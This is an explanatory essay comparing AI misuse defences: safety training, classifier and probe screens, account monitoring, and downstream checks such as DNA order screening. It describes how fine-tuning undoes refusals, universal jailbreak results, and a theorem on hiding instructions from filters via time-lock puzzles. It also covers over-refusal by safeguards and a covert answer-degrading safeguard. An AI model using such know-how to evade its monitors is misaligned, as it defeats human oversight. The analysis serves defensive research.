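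Zou and colleagues tested the method on two small open-weight models, using direct harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. The average rate of harmful compliance fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B, while scores on a conversation test barely changed. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand known attacks, lowered the rate only to 31.7% for a Mistral model and noticeably worsened its conversation. These were strong results for 2024, but the tests covered attacks through prompts and internal activity, not fine-tuning.

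### How often current models comply

Published compliance rates are hard to compare because companies write their own tests and often fill them with requests that earlier models handled badly. In one of the clearer results, from August 2025, OpenAI's human reviewers rated answers to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts about illicit behaviour, which ranged from innocent to malicious. They judged about 15% of o3's answers and 10% of GPT-5's to be unsafe or borderline unsafe.

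For its September 2026 card, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra without its outer safeguards on Production Benchmarks, a set of difficult conversations. The model did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across the safety evaluations. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations do not represent ordinary use, because it built the set around cases where its existing models fell short.

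Anthropic's 2026 results show that newer models are not always safer. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 still had a high rate of harmless answers to single harmful requests, and that its rate of needless refusal was among the lowest of recent models. In September, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

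Both models handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's own website, where a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) includes safety guidance. This qualifies the claim that a model trained to be safe remains so wherever it is used. A company that connects to the model directly gets the trained behaviour but must write its own safety instructions.

Independent figures can mislead for a different reason. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Vals AI reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Separate safeguards around the model caused those refusals, so the figure is little evidence of what the model's training achieved.

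### Suppression and removal

A model that rarely complies with harmful requests may still be able to fulfill them. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes when it tests for dangerous capabilities, according to a company explanation quoted in *GPT-6 Astra: The System Card, Alignment and What Comes Next*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic likewise runs some of its evaluations on "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack safeguards.

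The main objection to post-training is that it often suppresses an ability without removing it, and more training can bring it back. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members rely on these methods, acknowledges that current safety training changes surface behaviour and that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. In the earlier work O'Brien and colleagues reviewed, hostile fine-tuning undid such safeguards within a few dozen to several hundred steps.

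Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless. Guo and colleagues began with safety-trained models that complied with close to 0% of the requests in HEx-PHI, a public test of harmful instructions. After they fine-tuned the models on 100 harmless examples, compliance rose to as much as 85.7%. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%, so the models lost far more of their refusals than of their general knowledge.

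Guo and colleagues saw a comparable collapse with randomly chosen examples and with those that conflicted least with safety training, although earlier researchers had blamed a few unusual examples whose effects conflicted with it. They attribute the collapse to refusal depending on only a few directions in which the weights can change. In the model they examined before safety training, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. Fine-tuning on the harmless examples then made refusals 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2 times for science questions.

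Inside the altered models, the signal for refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for compliance grew earlier and ended up stronger. Adding a few safety examples restored the refusals. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase had a smaller effect, halving harmful compliance without changing the weights. Such small interventions probably could not have brought refusals back if the model had lost its ability to recognise harm.

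*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in audio models, which still detected harmful content after fine-tuning had suppressed their refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that training on school mathematics problems weakened refusals substantially, though less than harmful data did. Its proposed fine-tuning method, which protects the parts of the model involved in refusing, preserved much more of the safety training. Guo and colleagues tested two other protective techniques, which worked with small amounts of data but became less effective as the amount grew.

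These remedies help a company that wants to keep a model's refusals when fine-tuning it, but someone who wants to remove the refusals will leave the remedies out.

Unlearning is meant to remove information rather than block it, but the usual tests cannot show whether it has. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, point out that testing a model's outputs gives the same result in either case. They propose looking for the relevant features in the middle layers and trying to reactivate them. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, likewise concludes that stronger suppression does not necessarily mean better removal. By this standard, circuit breaking is also mainly suppression, since its effect wore off even under harmless fine-tuning.

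### When users cannot change the weights

Defenders of post-training reply that most of this evidence concerns an attack that alters the model's weights. Users of a closed model can write prompts but cannot alter the weights, so the relevant question is how well the training withstands prompting.

O'Brien and colleagues' results give this reply some support. Against hostile prompts, circuit breaking worked about as well as data filtering. It did better against one of the two kinds of attack they tried and worse on average against the other. It was clearly worse only when they changed the model's weights.

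Companies that let customers fine-tune a closed model through their service are an exception. The Frontier Model Forum suggests screening the customers and their data, and comparing the model's safety before and after fine-tuning. The comparison is more important, because Guo and colleagues found that harmless examples can damage a model's safety, and a screen for harmful data would have passed those examples.

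OpenAI's September 2026 tests directly measured Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, again without the outer safeguards. Because the company had trained Astra against automated attackers, it took half the prompts in one set of tests from an attacker not used in the training. Astra refused at high rates. It also did better than earlier models on a harder test, in which the attacker could adapt its approach after each answer and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt.

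That last condition is demanding. If a model resisted 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, it would have only about a 37% chance of resisting 100 in a row. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each answer may succeed more often than this estimate implies. Developers can train against each jailbreak they discover, but this may also make the model refuse more legitimate requests. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic relies on training alone where the potential harm is greatest. OpenAI describes its jailbreak tests as measuring only one layer of protection, and Anthropic adds separate safeguards for biology and cybersecurity before it offers its strongest model to the public.

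### Harms that depend on intent and tone

Post-training has its clearest advantage over filtering when the harm lies in the user's intent or how the text reads, as with abuse, threats and sexual harassment. In OpenAI's controlled experiment, safe completions produced some of their largest safety gains on malicious requests for hateful content and on dual-use requests about illicit acts.

Intent may also become clear only over a whole conversation. OpenAI tested Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message revealed the danger, and reported that it did significantly better than its predecessor. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 raised concerns about the purpose of a request earlier in the conversation than previous models had.

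Training also works well against casual misuse on a large scale. Many people who ask for a cruel message about a classmate will give up after one or two tries, so a model that refuses 99% of such requests prevents most of the harm at almost no cost per request. The same refusal rate offers much less protection against a determined person who needs only one detailed answer about a pathogen. Training also does little to stop a fraudster who asks for a polite email about an unpaid invoice, because neither the wording nor the tone gives the model a reason to refuse.

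## The case for screening requests and answers

A company that runs a model as a service can add separate screens that check what users ask and what the model answers. Supporters of this approach don't expect training alone to make a model refuse every harmful request, and they want a second system that they can change quickly. The screen is usually a smaller model, so the company can retrain it in days or weeks without altering the main one. The main model keeps all its knowledge, and the company can loosen the screen for a vaccine laboratory while leaving it unchanged for everyone else.

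The operator also has information that the model lacks. When a person asks a question in a new conversation, the model has no record that they asked forty variations of it yesterday. The operator has that record, and its staff can close the account. All of this depends on the company keeping the model's weights private.

### Rules, examples and two classifiers

The best-documented screen is Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which starts from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. (This is separate from the constitution that guides Claude's behaviour.) The developers use the list to generate many artificial requests and answers, and train classifiers on them. They vary the examples to cover more forms of attack, and add large pools of harmless text to keep false positives down. When a new threat appears, they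 can revise the list and generate new examples without waiting to collect real attacks.

The first version had an input classifier that checked the user's prompt and an output classifier that checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop a harmful answer partway through. The output classifier alone defeated many known jailbreaks, and the input classifier caught attempts to get around the output classifier.

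The first version of this protection added 23% to the computation needed to run the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (January 2026) in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They acknowledge that these drawbacks limited its practical use, and their paper is largely an attempt to reduce them.

### Judging an answer together with its prompt

Further testing at Anthropic exposed a weakness in the two-classifier design. The output classifier did not receive the prompt, so some attacks succeeded by producing answers that looked harmless without the question. These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another. A misuser who gets past the classifiers may therefore get worse help. Cunningham and colleagues are not much reassured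 by this, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another that reduces capability less.

The solution was an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, taking the prompt into account each time. This didn't require a new training method, because the existing input classifier worked well in the role. However, that classifier was larger than the old output classifier and had to process every answer as well as every prompt, so the new arrangement used about 50% more compute than the old one.

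### A cheap first check

To reduce computation, the team added a smaller classifier that checks every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 10%, to the larger classifier for a decision. A false alarm at the first stage adds only a little computation, so the developers can make that stage very sensitive. The two stages together used less than a fifth as much computation as the single exchange classifier, although a good part of the saving came from a newer, more efficient second-stage model.

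The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's activations. The main model computes these numbers anyway in order to write its answer. At each token, the probe calculates

Probability of harm = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations from every layer, *w* is a list of learned weights that set how much each activation counts, *b* is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. During training, the team averaged the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not get a whole answer flagged. They also gave most weight to the places where the probe's scores for harm were highest. Otherwise, the probe would have learned to give middling scores to the harmless openings of harmful answers.

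A probe needs very little computation. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. On roughly 7,000 recorded attack conversations, the probe did almost as well as the separate classifier. Their mistakes overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers, so combining them worked better than using either alone. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

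In the finished system, the probe monitors all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. For those conversations, the decision is based on a weighted average of the two scores.

### What the testers achieved

Anthropic paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that work on most questions in a field. The testers had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

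| System | Cost relative to the older design | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe with second-stage classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

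The paper's headline figure, a 40-fold reduction in compute, compares the final system with the team's own exchange classifier. Compared with the older design, the reduction is about 29-fold. If the older design in this test used about as much compute as the 2025 original, the final system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the first version's 0.38%, but when they rebuilt the older design for these tests, its rate was only 0.073%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from something other than the new architecture, such as where they set the threshold for blocking. They measured the 0.05% during December 2025 in a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure counts every flagged request, so it includes any misuse as well as false positives.

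Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours, and none that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. At the older design's rate, they would have found about four high-risk jailbreaks in that many attempts. This is encouraging, but the numbers are so small that luck could explain part of the difference, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between some rounds.

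Results from a paid programme can also overstate a system's strength. No paid tester found a jailbreak that got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions at that level of detail. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The paper gives no comparable result for the final version. The emphasis on universal jailbreaks also makes the defence look stronger, because a misuser stuck on one step needs an answer to only one question.

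### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI built a similar system for biology in 2025 and has since extended it to chemistry and cybersecurity. A fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns one of these subjects. If it does, a second model, trained by OpenAI to reason about safety policy, assigns the answer to a threat category and blocks it if that category is high-risk. Cunningham and colleagues note that the first stage of their own system screens for jailbreak attempts, while OpenAI's screens for topics. Topics are easier to recognise, but a busy biology service would send a lot of innocent traffic to the second stage.

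With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that, like Anthropic's probes, monitor the model's activations. When they detect that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the answer and a separate check determines whether to resume or block it. OpenAI has to retrain these classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models. This somewhat weakens the claim that a screen is independent of the model it protects.

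The monitor is stricter than the model's own training. For example, it blocks help with troubleshooting experiments on respiratory viruses unless the user belongs to a vetted access programme. OpenAI published one outside test of Astra with its safeguards in place. The biosecurity group SecureBio found that the system refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. These figures combine the model's own refusals with the monitor's blocks, so they don't show how much the monitor contributed.

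### Watching accounts

A screen that judges one conversation at a time can miss a harmful project divided into innocent-looking parts. OpenAI assumes in its cybersecurity threat analysis that a user may combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products. When an account's activity passes a set threshold, the company's systems review it in more depth, and in some cases a person does too. OpenAI may also act on ambiguous requests if the account shows signs of malicious intent or steady escalation.

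The company can leave the account open and switch on the stricter refusals it trained into Astra for high-risk users. Its monitors also use more context for these accounts. OpenAI has worked more generally on carrying information from one conversation to the next.

OpenAI gives account monitoring a large role in its reasoning about biology. The company is less worried about one answer slipping past one safeguard, because it thinks a would-be attacker would need repeated, tailored help with many steps. Each further request gives the screen another chance to catch the person. This is a hypothesis about how attackers work, and it fits a novice better than an expert who needs help with a single obstacle. A banned user may also return under another name, so bans work better when new accounts are hard to open.

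Account monitoring requires the company to keep records of what people write. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping all traffic to models of that class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. One reason it gave was that attacks can be spread over many requests. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, to log each time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

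Some businesses cannot let a supplier keep any of their data. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a new arrangement that keeps the records in cloud storage the customer controls. Until that arrangement is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 with no data retention, which makes it harder for Anthropic to spot patterns in their use.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

A screen can pass a flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 took over Fable 5's flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the system told users about the switch. The same happened when the classifiers suspected distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing one. Anthropic argues that a good answer from a slightly weaker model is much better for an innocent user than a refusal.

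Because mistakes had milder consequences, the company could flag a wider range of requests. An Anthropic representative called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative", Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In biology, the classifiers initially blocked almost everything. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that a narrower rule was hard to write because a malicious user can describe a dangerous task in the same terms as legitimate research. For example, the researchers who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, had to isolate toxic components of snake venom, and work on a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

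Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution over several weeks, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the August update reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Students and patients with questions about laboratory results could now usually get an answer from Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic did not consider Fable 5 suitable for professional biology research.

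Anthropic reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1 produce 60% fewer false positives. Part of that reduction came from a change in the rules, which now let users search for software vulnerabilities but not develop ways to exploit them, so the classifier did not necessarily get better at telling good requests from bad.

Rerouting works only if the weaker model is safe enough to answer. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was less capable in biology than Fable 5 and could not help a malicious user as much. The company will have to make that judgement again each time it moves to a newer fallback model.

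Anthropic also introduced a safeguard that reduces the quality of Fable 5's answers, without telling the user, to hinder the development of competing models (Willison, 2026). The company estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Hiding the safeguard gives misusers less information about what triggered it, but an innocent user who receives a poor answer has no reason to report a false positive.

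### Repairing a screen

The export controls that the US government imposed on Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, tested how quickly a company can repair a screen. Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended the model for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

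Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. A developer could not have repeated pretraining in that time. The new classifier worked partly by blocking more overall, and it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

It is less clear how serious the fault was. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic attributes the limited damage to a "safety margin". It deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, accepting these false positives so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only this harmless material.

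After the episode, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The draft scores how much ability a technique unlocks, how many tasks it works on, how much skill it takes to use and how easily people can find it. A government might use such a scale to respond differently to a narrow jailbreak than to a universal one.

A company can fix only the faults it knows about. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers need to give outside researchers effective ways to report failures. Anthropic opened a programme for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks when it brought Fable 5 back.

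### How long experts need

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests safeguards by attacking them, provides the longest public record of how well they withstand attack. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. The institute attributes such progress to better training, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and faster repairs. It still found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

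Protection also varied widely. For one well-defended model, the experts needed about five hours to break the safeguards on biology but only 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. Two recent models from different companies differed by a factor of ten on the same subject. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and the institute concluded that protection depended mainly on how much effort a company had put into its defences.

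The results from 2026 do not show a steady rise. In February, the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In the spring, its experts developed a universal cybersecurity jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and The Decoder reported that the institute could not verify how well OpenAI's final fixes worked. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, the institute then found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6 was released, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks reported before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. The institute also made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 in a brief initial test, although more than 1,000 hours of testing in Anthropic's bounty programme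 had produced none.

These times don't form a single trend, because the earlier ones concern biology and most of the later ones concern cybersecurity, where much more legitimate work resembles misuse. The times also come from specialists, and the institute expects novices to take far longer.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that testers found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. In the same tests, the estimated cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A misuser who can choose between services will probably pick one that is cheap to jailbreak, so one company's excellent screen protects the public mainly against abilities that other companies' models lack.

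The AI Security Institute expects strong safeguards to give defenders time to prepare. As training gets cheaper, someone will eventually release a model as capable as the leading ones without adequate protection. Until then, good screens on those leading models delay cheap access to the dangerous ability. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer".

### Can a weak filter supervise a strong model?

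Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that some of these failures reflect a mathematical limit. They consider a filter that checks prompts before the model receives them. The filter's designers can query the model freely while building the filter, but they cannot look inside the model. The filter must let ordinary prompts through and run much faster than the model. If the filter were as powerful as the model, the operator could use it instead of the model, but the filter would then need its own supervision.

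Their main theorem states that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell apart from the innocent ones. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which cryptographers designed to keep a message sealed until someone has done a fixed amount of computation. In the best-known kind, the solution is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

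where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers, *r* is a random number and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. As far as anyone knows, a person without the primes has to square *r* and then keep squaring the result, *t* times in sequence, and extra processors do not help. The person who made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Ball and colleagues prove that an innocent-looking prompt could conceal an instruction sealed in this way. A model with enough time can open it, while a faster filter cannot even detect that the prompt contains a puzzle.

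The theorem shows that such a model can exist. Ball and colleagues design theirs specifically to find and open the puzzles, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that weaknesses that at first look artificial have often led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They also prove versions of the theorem that hold against much more powerful filters, but these require the model to cooperate with the attacker, for instance by sharing a secret key.

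They conclude from this that filters with no access to a model's internals cannot make it safe. That goes further than the theorem, which does not establish whether any model now in use can defeat every fast filter. The theorem also does not directly cover Anthropic's probes or OpenAI's activation classifiers, which use the model's internal activity. It is more relevant to a system whose first stage is a small outside classifier, because a powerful second stage cannot help with a request that never reaches it. The AI Security Institute raises the possibility that, in practice, a more capable model could similarly be easier to attack if it understands messages that its weaker monitor does not.

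The theorem also rules out only complete protection, which developers do not promise. Anthropic thinks preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and aims to make the remaining ones take enough time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. A screen that takes an expert many hours to defeat can meet that aim, provided the company also monitors accounts and fixes flaws quickly.

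Ball and colleagues prove a separate result about filtering answers, which holds even when the filter uses more computation than the model. The result assumes that neither the filter nor the model can directly check whether an answer is harmful. Many dangerous answers are easier to judge, and they accept that a filter for those is simple to build. Their example of a hard case is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude certain kinds of client. Recognising the harm may require knowing who those clients are and what happens to them once the company follows the plan.

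## The case for guarding the steps after the output

The business plan in Ball and colleagues' example does no harm until a company carries it out. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think most misuse of AI works this way. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context the model does not have. They conclude that defences should be mainly at the places where people try to use the output, such as an inbox, a bank or a chemical supplier.

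### What the model cannot see

Their main example is the phishing email. A typical one tells an employee that a project has an urgent deadline and asks them to open an attachment. Colleagues send each other emails like this every day. The malicious part is the attachment or linked web page, which the criminal never has to show the model. So a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

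Disinformation raises the same difficulty. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media research that found true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. They also argue that most of an attacker's questions in biology would be about ordinary laboratory work, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to guarantee that it never helped an attacker.

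In Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, the safeguard works as intended and the misuser still succeeds. This complaint differs from the one about jailbreaks, which they regard as potentially fixable.

They allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. The essay originally listed sexual images of adults made without consent as another exception, but a reader pointed out that the model has no information about who has consented. The only safe rule is to refuse all intimate images. Many developers accept that rule because users lose much less from it than from a ban on emails. The context argument therefore allows blocking at the model if the developer can accept losing the whole category.

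Engineers in older industries already work this way. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in the conditions where people will use it, which for a self-driving car include the road layout, speed limit and weather. The paper calls this "downstream" safety and contrasts it with "upstream" work on large language models, which mostly looks at what a model can do apart from any particular application.

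A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* accepts several of the essay's points but objects to a general rule. Some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, and the reply argues that developers need skill and care to choose between them. Anthropic's experience with its biology safeguards for Fable 5 later gave the reply some support. The safeguards at first blocked almost everything, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted, but the later update showed that a developer can block much less than all bioengineering.

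Narayanan and Kapoor also think the operator is better placed than the model to detect misuse. An analyst who reviews an account after the fact may have hundreds of requests to examine, and sometimes an actual attack as evidence of intent. They consider such a review far easier than judging each request as it arrives. The context argument is therefore strongest against refusal training, which has to work from a single conversation, and weaker against the account monitoring that Anthropic and OpenAI now do.

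Narayanan and Kapoor concede that defences outside the model "impose a great cost on the rest of society". For example, everyone now has to learn that a realistic video proves nothing. They think developers have a moral duty to bear part of this burden, but that the law has no way to make them. They also think companies have less incentive to look for misuse they cannot prevent. A company that discovers a dangerous output can train the model to stop producing it and take the credit, but if it discovers that its model is useful to hackers in ways it cannot block, it has only bad news to publish. They would therefore have outsiders do this testing in order to warn the people who run the defences.

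### Adapting to capabilities that will spread anyway

Bernardi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. They note that falling training costs let more developers each year build models with any given ability. Even if a model could see all the context it needed, a safeguard inside it would protect people only from that model. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want to reduce the harm expected from an ability once it has spread to a given extent, which they call societal adaptation.

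Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into avoidance, which makes an attack harder to attempt, defence, which keeps an attempt from succeeding, and remedy, which limits the damage. In their spear-phishing case, the hidden contact details are avoidance, the second person's approval is defence, and the false documents are remedy. New abilities will keep appearing, so society has to spot risks and respond to them repeatedly. They call its capacity to do this "resilience".

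Narayanan and Kapoor discussed resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which treats AI as a general-purpose technology that society will absorb gradually, as it did electricity. They defended resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), which compares it with nonproliferation, the attempt to keep a dangerous capability in few hands. Nonproliferation has been at least partly enforceable for nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. AI has no such ingredient, and they estimate that the best public models are at most a few months behind the leading ones.

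They don't object to using those months. Testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and they regard US export controls on chips as a modest measure. But a government that wanted to keep an ability scarce for years would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps control where researchers may work. If somebody then found a much cheaper way to train models, a country that had relied on scarcity would have no other defence ready.

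Narayanan and Kapoor's precedent is the early internet, when fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites. Companies paid people to report flaws, automated their testing and got better at patching, and governments did not ration computers. The tools that found flaws fastest were freely available to both attackers and defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this was painful, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

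The weakest part of the argument is political. Restricting a handful of AI companies may take one executive order, while building resilience takes legislation, money and cooperation among agencies, and then action by thousands of hospitals, utilities and suppliers. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on building resilience "underwhelming", so their alternative to restriction depends on governments doing this better than they have so far.

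They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, yet their own proposals for biology include better screening of DNA orders, which is also a chokepoint. The screening would not stand alone, since they also propose tracking dangerous materials and paying experts to look for gaps. How brittle a chokepoint is depends on how easily people can get around it, and the clearest measurements of that come from research on spam.

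### How researchers found the weak point in spam

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) studied which part of the spam business would be hardest to replace. They gathered nearly a billion links from three months of spam sent in 2010 and used automated browsers to follow them to shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. For each shop, they traced the company that had registered its web address and the computers that hosted its pages.

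The many shops belonged to a few dozen sales networks, which supplied the goods, took the payments and gave the spammers a commission. To trace the money, the researchers made purchases with prepaid Visa cards from a company that agreed to share the details of each transaction, including the number that identifies the merchant's bank. Of 120 attempted purchases, 76 passed authorisation and 56 settled.

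In a study of spam by Levchenko and colleagues, three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for 95% of the spam-advertised goods. No other part of the chain was nearly as concentrated and as hard to replace. A spammer can replace a lost web address in minutes for a few dollars, but a seller who loses a bank has to persuade another to accept a high-risk business, which takes time and money and may fail. The researchers suggested that banks that issue cards to Western customers could refuse certain payments to the banks the spammers used.

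Brand owners and card networks soon tried something close to this. They made their own test purchases, identified the sellers' banks and complained, and the banks closed the accounts. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) tracked the effects over two years. Sellers could not quickly replace the lost accounts, and some gave up. Others moved to new banks and began vetting customers to keep test buyers out. The pressure worked best when brand owners kept it up, because sellers left alone for long enough could usually recover.

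The payment system worked as a chokepoint because nearly every seller needed it, few banks would serve them, and replacing a bank was slow. Card networks and companies such as software makers also had the power and a reason to act, because the networks had rules against illegal sales and the companies were losing money.

DNA synthesis has some of these features, but each order that screening misses matters far more than a missed spam payment. A spam business needs thousands of sales, so closing accounts can ruin it even if many payments get through, whereas a person who wants to make a pathogen may need only one successful order. Screening can still discourage many people and delay others.

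### How DNA suppliers screen an order

A laboratory that needs a gene usually orders it by submitting its sequence through a supplier's website, and the supplier synthesises the DNA and mails it. In 2002, researchers made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that this experiment led private organisations to take the first steps against misuse, and that by the mid-2000s they had written screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily.

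To screen an order, software compares the requested sequence with databases of known genes, looking for a close match to a "sequence of concern", a stretch of DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Most orders match no sequence of concern and go straight to production. The supplier also confirms that the customer and their institution exist, that the delivery address belongs to them, and that no government has placed them under sanctions.

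When the software flags a sequence, a human specialist reviews it. Dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives, so the flagged sequence may be harmless. If the match is real, the specialist considers whether the customer has a plausible use for the sequence, and may ask about the project and the laboratory's safety approvals. A vaccine researcher with the right paperwork normally receives the order. If doubts remain, the supplier can refuse the order and tell the authorities.

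A DNA supplier has the customer's name and address and an exact description of the DNA they want, whereas a language model has only the user's account of themselves. In that respect, DNA screening meets Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for a check made in context.

Even so, the supplier has trouble judging intent. Edward You represented the FBI when the US government drew up its first guidance in 2010. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he recalls that officials asked what people were ordering and with what intent. They built lists and software for the first question, on which they had more expertise, and did much less about the second. He now thinks they should have brought in people who understood logistics and the relationship between customers and vendors.

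Measurement has developed just as unevenly. EBRC (2025), a research group for engineering biology, advised the US government to focus outside testing on sequence screening for now. Several organisations were preparing to run these tests with a dataset from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The other parts of the process, including customer checks, still needed measurable standards.

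For most of this history, screening has been voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, agreed to screen both orders and customers, and the group has estimated that they hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That is high for a voluntary scheme, but suppliers outside it can avoid the expense of screening, and a misuser would prefer to buy from them.

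### The US policy of November 2026

In 2024, the US government began using its research budget to change this. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes rules under which scientists with federal life-science grants could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. However, the framework relied largely on suppliers to declare that they complied. An executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace it. The White House published the replacement on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline.

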